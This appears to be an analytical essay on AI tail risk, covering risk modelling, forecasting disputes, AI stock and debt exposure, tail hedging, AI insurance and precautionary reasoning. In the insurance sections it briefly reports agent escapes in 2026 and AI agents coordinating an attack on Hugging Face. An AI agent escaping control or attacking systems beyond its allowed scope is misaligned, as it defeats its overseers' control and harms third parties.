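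Engineers break the problem into smaller steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In a *fault tree*, an analyst starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In an *event tree*, she starts with a single failure and works forwards through what might happen next. She then estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the probabilities along each path.

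Suppose a terrorist needs to get past an AI model's safeguards, obtain a working design for a weapon and then build it, and that each step has a 10 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole plan has a 0.1 percent chance. But someone skilled enough to manage the first step may be much better than average at the others. If such a person has a 50 percent chance at each of the other two steps, the plan's chance rises to 2.5 percent, 25 times as high. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook this link between steps, and that most of them measure only what a model can do. A model's score on a biology test can inform an estimate of harm, but the estimate also needs to cover who would misuse the model and what would stop them.

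Touzet and colleagues themselves raise serious objections. Nuclear engineers can calculate from a reactor's design how it will behave, and they can build in hard limits for the worst accidents as well as estimate probabilities. Developers can't yet give similar guarantees for large AI models, because nobody designed the models' inner workings part by part. Data are sparse, the technology changes quickly, and the distribution of losses may have a fat tail. They also say nobody has established how well laboratory tests predict real-world harm, or how much risk society should accept.

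Even so, a fault tree has an advantage over a forecaster's 3 percent, because two people who disagree about the total can find the step where they differ and look for evidence about it. For instance, a laboratory can't run a test of human extinction, but it could test how often a model's safeguards fail.

### Does foresight need a blueprint?

Some critics think trying to put a probability on an AI catastrophe is pointless. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) quotes a video in which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi discusses the idea that AI will soon build machines smarter than people. She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations this would take, because anyone who knew would already have built such a machine. She concludes that the prediction is purely speculative and that there is no rational basis for worrying about it.

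Olle Häggström, a mathematician at the same Stockholm institute, replies that this would rule out concern about any technology that doesn't exist yet. Economists would also have to stop forecasting growth, because much of the growth they predict comes from inventions nobody has made. He gives the example of Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was justified, and the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons was baseless.

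Häggström adds that ignoring a technology until it exists amounts to trial and error. This has worked well for most inventions, because when one inventor crashed a plane, others could improve the design. If a superintelligent AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

Häggström is right that people can have good reasons to worry about a machine before they know how to build it. But he chose his example with hindsight, and many predicted inventions never arrived. The physicists who warned of an atomic bomb in 1939 also had no blueprint for one, but they knew part of the mechanism worked because chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom a few months earlier. Häggström accepts that evidence matters, and he recommends technical research on whether AI can speed up its own development. His argument refutes the claim that we can ignore the danger, but we can't tell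 from it whether the chance is 10 percent or one in 10,000.

### Should the numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might be dangerous and that people can forecast unique events, but they don't think governments should base policy on a probability of extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify such a probability in only three ways. She can point to similar past cases, as a car insurer does. She can use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they work out the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. Or she can ask people to trust her forecasting record. They argue that extinction by AI has no similar past cases, no reliable theory and no relevant forecasting record, so any probability is a guess.

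Forecasters can't easily get a probability from past data. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction. But that trend line would describe today's AI, and people are worried about later AI.

A number can also make a guess look like a measurement. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI disaster at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate was at least roughly a thousand times lower. They also suspect that many estimates are too high, since people who fear AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting.

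They also make a weaker argument for this, that the logarithmic score encourages uncertain forecasters to answer near the top of their range. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or one in a million, her best answer is the average, about 1 percent. But the average is also the right figure for calculating expected losses. The engineers in the earlier example had to count the small chance of a hidden fault for the same reason.

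*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts let people see who predicts AI progress well, and that they can be used alongside scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about forecasting progress, and support forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects because people can check them.

A reader of their essay raised a harder objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, how can they be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse? They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't reduce the risk. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, describes what they see as the median outcome and warns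 that drastic measures would do great harm if AI turns out to be normal. But a median doesn't show how bad the rare outcomes are. Yudkowsky's losing bet had a median outcome of a $10 gain. To weigh the harm of drastic measures against the harm of doing too little, they also need some idea of how likely AI is to turn out normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. A simple calculation can identify them. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. It pays for itself if the risk is above 0.1 percent, so both the superforecasters' 2.13 percent and the experts' 12 percent would justify it. If the precaution cost $500 billion, the risk would have to be above 5 percent, and only the experts' estimate would justify it. Both estimates could be far too high. If the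 true risk were one in a million, the $10 billion would buy only about $10 million of protection. But anyone who rejected the cheaper precaution for that reason would have to defend the claim that the risk is below 0.1 percent.

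## What does tail risk mean for investors and insurers in AI?

A government can often judge a precaution by its average benefit, because it can absorb the loss if the precaution is wasted, but an investor who could lose everything also has to consider the worst possible outcomes.

Suppose an investment has a 95 percent chance each year of gaining 30 percent and a 5 percent chance of becoming worthless. Its average return is 23.5 percent a year (0.95 × 1.30 = 1.235). If many people each put in $1,000 and leave it there for 20 years, they will end up with about $68,000 on average. But each person has only a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of avoiding a crash and ending up with about $190,000, and a 64 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

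Losing everything is a form of *ruin*, a loss so large that later gains can't make up for it. A run of wins could hide the negative average return of Yudkowsky's bet. This investment does have a high average return, but most people who leave all their money in it never benefit from it.

In 1956, John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, worked out how much of their money people should stake on a repeated bet if they want it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. If a bet pays b dollars for each dollar staked with probability p, and loses the stake with probability q, the *Kelly rule* is

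share to stake = p − q/b

Here that is 0.95 − 0.05/0.30, or about 78 percent. The investor keeps the other 22 percent in cash and rebalances to this split every year. The table shows what happens to $1,000 over 20 years if cash earns nothing. The typical result is the median, which is 19 good years and one crash.

| Share invested each year | Average result | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $3,100 | $3,000 |
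| 50% | $9,200 | $7,100 |
| 78% | $29,000 | $12,000 |
| 90% | $46,000 | $9,400 |
| 99% | $66,000 | $1,400 |
| 100% | $68,000 | $0 |

Investing a larger share of one's money always raises the average result, because the few people who never experience a crash become extremely rich. But the typical result peaks when 78 percent is invested and then collapses, because yearly results multiply, so one total loss wipes out any number of gains.

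The rule also requires knowing the odds. If the chance of a crash were 10 percent instead of 5, the best stake would fall to 57 percent. An investor who staked 78 percent would lose money in the long run if the chance were above about 12 percent. Yet by the exact version of the rule of three, 20 years in a row without a crash are consistent with a chance of up to 14 percent. Staking half as much is safer, because the investor would still make money if the chance were 14 percent. If the chance were 5 percent, though, the smaller stake would lower long-run growth from about 13 to 8 percent a year.

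### How much of the stock market depends on AI?

Nobody knows how likely AI shares are to crash, and even a severe crash would probably not make all of them worthless. But many people have more invested in AI than they realise, because they save through index funds, which hold shares in every company in an index in proportion to its value. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco (2026) counted 41 AI-related companies that made up 48.68 percent of the S&P 500 in October.

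Of the earlier booms that Bianco compared, only the railroads reached a larger share. They made up 63 percent of the US stock market around 1900, according to Bank of America figures in Hindustan Times' *In 2000, the S&P 500 crashed 49%* (2026). But his list of AI stocks is broad and includes eight utilities. Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone made up 30.8 percent of the S&P 500 in early November, according to finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026). Several of them earn most of their money from products other than AI.

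AI shares began to fall soon after the Nasdaq index set a record on October 6. By November 25, an index of chipmakers was more than 43 percent below its June peak, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). If all of Bianco's 41 companies fell that far and other shares stayed the same, the S&P 500 would lose about 21 percent.

So far, the whole market has done much better than that. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 on December 4, about 7 percent below its record close of October 5. It fell that day after reports that OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year, no higher than it had been two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). In September, Axios had reported a figure close to $70 billion. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the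 red as tech stocks stumble* says OpenAI may list its shares next year. Until it does, outsiders have to judge its finances from conflicting leaks.

### Building with borrowed money

Debt can turn a bad year for AI into ruin for a single company. A company that borrows three-quarters of the price of a data centre loses everything it put in if the building's value falls by a quarter. Debt nearly ruined the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998.

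Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold more than $370 billion of bonds between January and early November. That was about a fifth of the bonds sold by US companies with good credit ratings, according to The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. Estimates of total AI-related borrowing in 2026 range from $599 billion to more than $680 billion, depending on which deals analysts count, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

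Some borrowers are much safer than others. In October, analysts at Morgan Stanley said that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could withstand higher borrowing costs, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry* (2026). All four have large businesses that don't depend on AI.

CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, has no such cushion. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.6 billion, spent $9.4 billion on expansion and owed $640 million in interest, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion* (2026). By late November, investors demanded a yield of almost 18 percent to buy its bonds.

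Oracle is somewhere in between. In October, insuring its debt against default cost a record 3.25 percent of the debt's value per year. Under the common assumption that lenders would recover 40 percent of their money after a default, this price implies a default risk of about 5 percent a year. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for bearing the risk.

The companies involved also depend on one another. Nvidia has preliminary agreements with investment firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion, and its chief executive says it may guarantee up to $125 billion of this. If it does, it will be much like a seller of put options. It would have to pay when its customers couldn't repay their debts, which is also when they would stop buying its chips. The economist Jeremy Stein warns that some data centres rely on loans from non-bank lenders whose connections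 nobody fully understands, according to ABC Color's *El "problema del pavo" pone a prueba la confianza de Wall Street* (2026).

### Taleb's advice on AI shares

Taleb expects AI to be very profitable, but not necessarily for the companies that investors now favour. In a February interview with Kniazhevich (2026), he said that pioneers have often been displaced, and he predicted bankruptcies among software companies. He also said that markets were underpricing tail risk and that the danger was "a large drawdown", not a small correction. In early October, around the time of the Nasdaq's record, he called the market's tail risk unprecedented and advised investors to hedge instead of predicting, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *“黑天鹅之父”塔勒布：股市尾部风险空前，建议投资者对冲而非预测* (2026).

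One of his examples is the personal computer. Apple helped create the market and later came close to bankruptcy, while IBM took the lead and then had its own crisis, according to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a television interview. But Apple recovered and became one of the most valuable companies in the world, so shareholders who kept their stock did extremely well.

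Displacement also matters less to an investor who owns shares in every company in the field. Suppose nine out of ten AI companies fail and the tenth returns 30 times the money. Someone who picks one at random has a 90 percent chance of losing everything, while someone who puts the same amount into each of the ten triples her money. Spreading the money this way fails if the winner is a company that doesn't exist yet. It also gives little protection if the companies share lenders and customers, because they may then all fail together.

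Taleb's claim that tail risk is underpriced is hard to test because that would require knowing the true risk. He also has a commercial interest in the claim, since he advises Universa Investments, a firm that sells protection against market crashes. The autumn's losses fit his warning, but he had also given it in February, when he said the rally might continue.

ABC Color compares investors in AI to Taleb's turkey. The comparison fits those who treat four years of rising prices as proof that nothing can go wrong, but not those who were buying default insurance on large technology companies. Purchases of that insurance rose from $2 billion a week in July to more than $9 billion a week in September.

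### What does caution cost?

Investors who avoided technology shares missed large gains. CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026) reports that in early November, after a month of falling prices, these shares were still up more than 200 percent since October 2022, nearly double the gain of the S&P 500.

The price of the shares had also dropped, from more than 32 times the next year's expected profits in October 2025 to about 17 times, slightly less than for the market as a whole. But some of those expected profits come from AI companies buying from one another, so they could shrink quickly if spending slowed.

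A *tail hedge* lets investors keep their shares and pay for protection against a crash, usually by buying put options. According to 聯合新聞網's *最兇漲勢來了？*, a Taiwanese news report, Universa's hedge can look like a steady loss for long periods, but it returned 4,144 percent in the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets. An investor with half a percent of her portfolio in a hedge that did this well would have gained about 21 percent of the whole portfolio, enough to cover about 41 years of losing half a percent a year on the hedge.

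AQR Capital Management, another American investment firm, has long disputed the value of such hedges. Like Jorion, it considers put options overpriced, and it argues that people who fear a crash can own fewer shares instead. Universa responds that investors should judge a hedge by its effect on the whole portfolio, not by its own average return.

Both arguments can be correct. Suppose an investment gains 30 percent in most years and has a 5 percent chance of becoming worthless. Suppose also that a contract pays $10 for every $1 spent on it if the investment becomes worthless, and nothing otherwise. On average the contract returns 50 cents per dollar, so it is a bad purchase by itself.

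Suppose an investor puts 95 percent of her money into the investment and 5 percent into the contract each year. In a good year she gains 23.5 percent, the same as she would with 78 percent invested and the rest in cash, while a crash leaves her with half her money instead of 22 percent. Her typical result after 20 years rises from $12,000 to about $28,000. But if the contract paid less than about $4.30 per dollar, she would do better with cash.

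The dispute is largely about whether actual options are cheap enough, which depends on how often crashes happen. A hedge also helps only investors who keep paying for it, and CalPERS, California's public pension fund, gave up its hedge with Universa shortly before the 2020 crash.

### Losses that shareholders don't bear

An investor can protect herself by investing less, but the public can't choose how exposed it is to a company's decisions. The law also gives shareholders *limited liability*, which means they can lose the money they invested but don't have to pay for any further harm the company does.

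Suppose an AI company worth $50 billion is deciding whether to release a model. There is a 99 percent chance that the release earns $2 billion and a 1 percent chance that it causes $1 trillion of damage and bankrupts the company. The average result in billions of dollars is

for shareholders: 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 50 = +1.48

for society as a whole: 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −8.02

Shareholders who knew these odds exactly would still gain from the release. A company worth only $1 billion would have even less reason to hold back, since its owners could lose at most $1 billion. Debt has a similar effect, because lenders bear part of the loss.

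Private interests can also make a company too cautious, because customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it. If the model were worth $10 billion more to them than its price, its release would be good for society on average. A company that ignored such benefits might cancel a different model that the public would be better off having.

If the law required the company to insure against the $950 billion of damage it could not pay for, an insurer would have to charge at least 1 percent of that, or $9.5 billion, to avoid losing money on average. The release would cost far more than the $2 billion it could earn, and shareholders would oppose it. The requirement works only if an insurer can estimate the risk and has enough money to pay the claim.

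### Fewer incidents, larger losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether insurers can do either for AI. Its co-authors include people from insurers, universities and AI developers. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for AI agents and so stands to gain if insurers rely on such standards.

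Trout and colleagues combine several public sources into an index of AI incidents and another of AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew by about 100 percent a year and use by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. They suggest that the technology became more reliable and that people learned where they could trust it.

The largest losses from AI seem to have grown. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also brought wrongful death cases, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

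These examples don't show how much the average loss has grown. The table assumes that it grew tenfold and sets every figure for 2023 at 1.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | 1 | 19 |
| Incidents | 1 | 3.8 |
| Incidents per use | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average loss per incident (assumed) | 1 | 10 |
| Expected loss per use | 1 | 2 |
| Expected loss in total | 1 | 38 |

If AI became one-fifth as likely to cause an incident per use, but the average loss per incident grew tenfold, an insurer would have to charge twice as much per use. If the average loss grew less than fivefold, the expected loss per use would fall. When losses have a fat tail, whether the expected loss has risen or fallen can depend on a few huge claims that may not have happened yet.

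Trout and colleagues have serious doubts about their index. It covers only three years, and some of the data for 2023 are missing. It mixes press reports of actual harm with lawsuits and with accounts and content that companies blocked, sometimes before any harm occurred. The counts also depend on how hard companies look for misuse and how much they disclose. Most of the usage figures describe consumers, but insurers worry mainly about AI agents used at work.

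The finding that incidents per use fell is fairly robust. If any one source is left out, the 2025 rate is still 11 to 31 percent of its 2023 level. But the one comparison based on a single company's data shows a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so incidents per message fell by about an eighth. The data also end before the agent escapes of 2026. An insurer could reasonably conclude from these figures that use has grown faster than incidents, but couldn't use them to set a price.

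### Insurance that nobody priced

Most insurers already cover AI without having decided to. A law firm's malpractice policy may cover bad advice without mentioning AI. If the firm's AI agent invents a legal precedent and a client loses a case because of it, the insurer may have to pay. This is *silent coverage*, where a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk by name. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026.

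Insurers may also be too confident in their customers. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different businesses, and underwriters may have chosen better-run customers, but Trout and colleagues doubt these differences explain the whole gap.

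Many insurers are now adding exclusions, clauses that remove AI-related losses from a policy's cover. Standard wording for these clauses became available to American insurers in January 2026. Exclusions protect an insurer from claims it didn't factor into its premiums, but leave its customers without cover. A business can buy a separate AI policy, though limits so far reach only about $50 million. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

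Even a clear exclusion can be hard to apply. Suppose a policy excludes faults in the underlying model but covers mistakes in how a business set it up. Without detailed records, nobody may be able to tell which caused a loss. Insurers also have to define a single event. After September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. If a thousand businesses lose money because of one error in a model's training data, a court might have to decide whether that counts as one event or a thousand.

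Insurers can help reduce a risk by sharing information about it. In the United States, anaesthetists and their insurers pooled confidential records of malpractice claims to learn what was going wrong. The death rate fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and doctors who adopted the recommended practices paid lower premiums. But insurers have also sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect against lawsuits. Trout and colleagues conclude that governments will probably have to require companies to disclose severe incidents.

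### One cause, many claims

Insurers depend on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $10 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is less than 0.2 percent, so a modest reserve is enough.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault in it that has a 1 percent chance each year of hitting all of them at once. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It has an 82 percent chance of going 20 years without a claim. Its managers may take those 20 years as proof that they chose their customers well, although they have never seen the event that would bankrupt the company.

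*Accumulation risk* is the risk that one event causes losses for many policyholders at once. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses build on, and three companies provide about 60 percent of the cloud computing. One court ruling could also expand liability for thousands of policyholders. Agents from different businesses could also set off chain reactions among themselves. In July, agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face, which showed that agents can coordinate without anyone intending it.

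Some features of the industry reduce the danger. Most application developers keep a second company's model as a backup, and each supplier offers several models that tend to fail in different ways. Developers also replace their software so quickly that a hidden fault may disappear before it causes harm. None of this would help much against a fault that every model shared.

Insurers invest the premiums they collect, often in corporate bonds, and the five large technology companies now account for a fifth of new bonds from borrowers with good credit. A severe AI accident could therefore lead to many claims at once while lowering the value of the assets insurers would use to pay them.

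### Who can pay for the largest losses?

Trout and colleagues use about $50 billion in losses as a rule of thumb for what private insurers can cover. They expect insurers to offer limited cover for smaller AI disasters, such as an outage like the one a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in 2024, which cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. They call larger disasters "societal-scale risks" and think private insurers could hardly cover them at all. For comparison, they put US losses at about $150 billion for the September 11 attacks and $20 trillion for COVID-19, in 2026 dollars.

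One way to cover larger losses is a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. American nuclear power companies run one, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Since an accident at any plant could cost all the members money, each has a reason to watch the others. AI developers could do the same. But only a handful of companies lead the field, so each would bear a large share of any claim, and an accident that damaged trust in AI would probably hurt all of them just when they had to pay.

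*Catastrophe bonds* could bring in money from other investors. Buyers earn a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. If such a bond paid 3 percentage points more than a safe one, and buyers stood to lose everything, they would roughly break even at a 3 percent yearly chance of disaster. The public could therefore read the price as an estimate of the risk by people with money at stake. That estimate might be poor, since developers know much more about their models than buyers do. An insurer would still need someone to study the risk, perhaps through detailed scenarios like those Carpenter and colleagues propose.

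Changes to liability law could make companies pay for more of the harm they risk. *Strict liability* makes a company pay for certain kinds of harm even if it took reasonable care. If the damage bankrupted the company, the law could make other AI developers pay the rest. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of the co-authors, has also proposed larger punitive damages after a near miss. Suppose an accident caused $10 million of harm but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion. A court could add $100 million to the award so that the company also paid for the risk it took. Other scholars would limit punitive damages to make liability easier to insure.

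Only a government has enough money to cover the very largest losses. The Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of nuclear accidents in the United States into layers. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible beyond that. Trout and colleagues credit this system with giving insurers the confidence to cover nuclear power while still exposing the industry to large losses. They also say that insurers rated nuclear risks with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, but this is hard to check for the largest losses because the worst accidents have been so rare.

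Terrorism insurance shows what can happen without such a plan. After September 11, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies. Major construction projects stopped because banks had required borrowers to carry this insurance. Airlines could not fly without cover until the government stepped in. Deaths and destroyed property accounted for only about $56 billion of the estimated $150 billion in losses. Much of the rest came from frightened consumers changing their behaviour, so better insurance would have prevented only part of it.

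The US government then promised to share the cost of future attacks, and insurers returned to the market. The terrorism programme is a subsidy, unlike the nuclear scheme, which has earned the government a small profit. There is evidence that the subsidy has encouraged people to take more risk. A similar promise could give AI companies less reason to be careful, unless they had to pay for it and bear a large first share of any loss.

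Trout and colleagues acknowledge that no institution can insure against human extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or file a claim. They think insuring smaller disasters with similar causes could still help, because it would give insurers a financial reason to find and reduce those causes.

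## How should governments and developers act before a disaster has happened?

Private insurers can't cover the largest AI disasters, so governments and developers have to decide how much to give up now to make one less likely. The usual tool is cost-benefit analysis, in which an analyst multiplies each possible gain and loss by its probability and recommends the option with the best total. This works badly when a loss could be total and nobody knows its probability.

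### A rule against ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that society should refuse certain risks however large the expected gain. Under their rule, if there is reason to suspect that an action could cause severe harm worldwide, no one should take it until it is nearly certain to be safe, and whoever wants to take it must prove that it is. The rule covers only harm that could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, such as human extinction. Taleb and colleagues accept cost-benefit analysis for smaller dangers.

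Part of their argument is that a small risk of ruin becomes large when it is repeated. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of being ruined, and someone who takes it 50,000 times has a 99 percent chance. They also treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is still infinite, so no finite gain can outweigh it.

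The argument about repetition assumes that the risk doesn't shrink quickly. If the chance of ruin were 1 percent this year and halved every year after, the total chance over all future years would be only about 2 percent. Someone who expects the dangerous period of AI to be short could accept such a risk, but would need a reason to think it will shrink.

Doubts about a forecast are a reason for more caution under this rule. Suppose a climate model predicts 3 degrees of warming, and 6 degrees would be disastrous. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the chance of disaster is about 0.1 percent. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees, the chance is about 7 percent. Likewise, if nobody can predict what advanced AI will do, that is a reason for more caution.

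Taleb and colleagues apply their rule to genetically modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear power. A reactor accident can be terrible, but its damage stays fairly local, and scientists have studied it closely. Modified plants can breed with wild ones and spread beyond anyone's control. By 2014, almost 90 percent of the corn grown in the United States was genetically modified.

Farmers have grown genetically modified crops commercially for about 30 years without a global disaster. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a risk of up to 10 percent a year, so it doesn't show on its own that the crops are safe. But most scientists who have studied them see no plausible way for them to ruin humanity. The precautionary principle also sets no threshold for how much suspicion should trigger a ban.

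### Precaution has risks too

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American law professor Cass Sunstein objects that a strong rule of this kind forbids everything, including doing nothing, because regulating a technology, allowing it and ignoring it can each endanger somebody. He thinks the rule seems useful only because people look at some dangers and overlook others. They notice losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.

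He agrees that even a low risk can justify regulation, and gives spending against terrorism as an example. He also distinguishes strong versions of the precautionary principle from the mild one that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage.

Golden rice shows the difficulty. Scientists modified it to supply a substance the body turns into vitamin A, which many poor people lack. Approving the rice exposes people to whatever risks the modification brings, while banning it may leave some of them without the vitamin. Taleb and colleagues argue that governments can add the vitamin to food in other ways, without taking a global risk.

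Their general answer to Sunstein is that he confuses personal risks with shared ones. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the mistake doesn't spread, and other people may learn from it. Progress has always depended on local failures like this, which their rule permits.

That answer works for most ordinary risks, but not when both choices could end in ruin. Suppose an AI system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction but would reduce the chance of extinction from a pandemic by 3 in 1,000. If both losses are infinite, multiplying them by their probabilities can't show which choice is better, but comparing the probabilities alone favours building the system. Taleb and his co-authors would generally rather remove existing dangers than add a new technology, since new interventions often have unforeseen effects. This preference is a sensible starting point, but a poor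 reason to reject a system that clearly reduced the total risk.

By the criteria in their 2014 paper, which is not about AI, a program that plans menus needs no special precaution, but an AI system that could copy itself across the internet might need a great deal. They also recommend barriers that stop a local failure from spreading. For AI, these could include keeping agents on separate networks and preventing them from messaging one another.

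### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found that cost-benefit analysis can fail when losses have no clear limit, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

Analysts have to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Suppose they know that outcomes follow a bell curve but don't know how wide it is. They have to allow for the possibility that it is wider than their data suggest, and averaging over all the possible widths produces a fat tail. More data make the tail thinner, but with any finite amount of data it stays fatter than a bell curve's.

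The argument also assumes that a loss of, say, $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. In a standard economic model, the value of one more dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. Combined with the fat tail, this makes the expected value of protecting the future infinite.

Weitzman gets a finite answer by assuming a worst case, which depends on how much people value the survival of civilisation. If λ stands for that value, the theorem is

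lim(λ→∞) E[M | λ] = +∞

M is how much consumption people today should be willing to give up to add one unit to future consumption, and E[M | λ] is its expected value for a given λ. As λ grows without limit, the recommended sacrifice does too.

In Weitzman's example, if λ is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the worst case leaves people with about 1 percent of what they consume now. An extra unit of consumption would be worth roughly 10,000 times as much to them as it is to people today. If λ is 1,000 times yearly consumption, they have 0.1 percent left, and an extra unit is worth about a million times as much. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst case therefore adds about 1 to the expected value of M with the smaller λ and about 100 with the larger. The right policy depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

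Weitzman also roughly estimated that if governments tightened climate policy only gradually, there was a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures wildly uncertain. They now look too high, because by 2021 climate scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

### Nordhaus's reply

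William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover many kinds of uncertainty. The theorem applies only if the tail is fat and the probability of a loss falls more slowly than the harm grows.

The table shows the difference with invented figures. Both cases have a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss. A loss ten times larger is 20 times less likely in the first case, but only five times less likely in the second.

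| Loss | Chance, first case | Adds to expected loss | Chance, second case | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | 1% | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.05% | $5 billion | 0.2% | $20 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.0025% | $2.5 billion | 0.04% | $40 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.000125% | $1.25 billion | 0.008% | $80 billion |

In the first case, the total approaches $20 billion as the analyst adds more rows. In the second, each row adds twice as much as the one before, so the total depends on where the analyst stops.

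*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of a rule against building near an earthquake fault. Planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in 100 years might keep houses 100 metres away. If preparing for much rarer earthquakes barely changes that distance, planners can ignore those earthquakes. If the distance keeps growing as they consider rarer earthquakes, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the analysis never reaches a best policy.

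He adds that the theorem doesn't compare any policies. Even if asteroids had an infinite expected cost, the very largest wouldn't affect how much to spend on deflection if nothing could deflect them. He also looked at past collapses in consumption and found that their tail was not fat enough to produce an infinite loss. This is weaker evidence, since Weitzman argued that we can learn little about the far end of the tail from past data.

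*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) responded to the first version of the critique. Weitzman cared more about the basic idea than the mathematics he had used to express it. Standard analyses recommended letting greenhouse gases approach 700 parts per million, about two and a half times the highest level in the previous 800,000 years. They estimated the damage from extreme heat by extending formulas chosen for small temperature changes. Other formulas fit the small changes equally well but lead to much stricter limits on emissions.

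Nordhaus is right that the infinite loss comes from Weitzman's assumptions. But a small expected loss can also come from assumptions that the people relying on it may not notice. An analyst could test for this dependence in either case by recalculating the result with a fatter tail and a higher limit on losses. If the recommended policy changes completely, the original calculation was not a sound basis for the original recommendation.

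### When can a tiny probability justify a huge cost?

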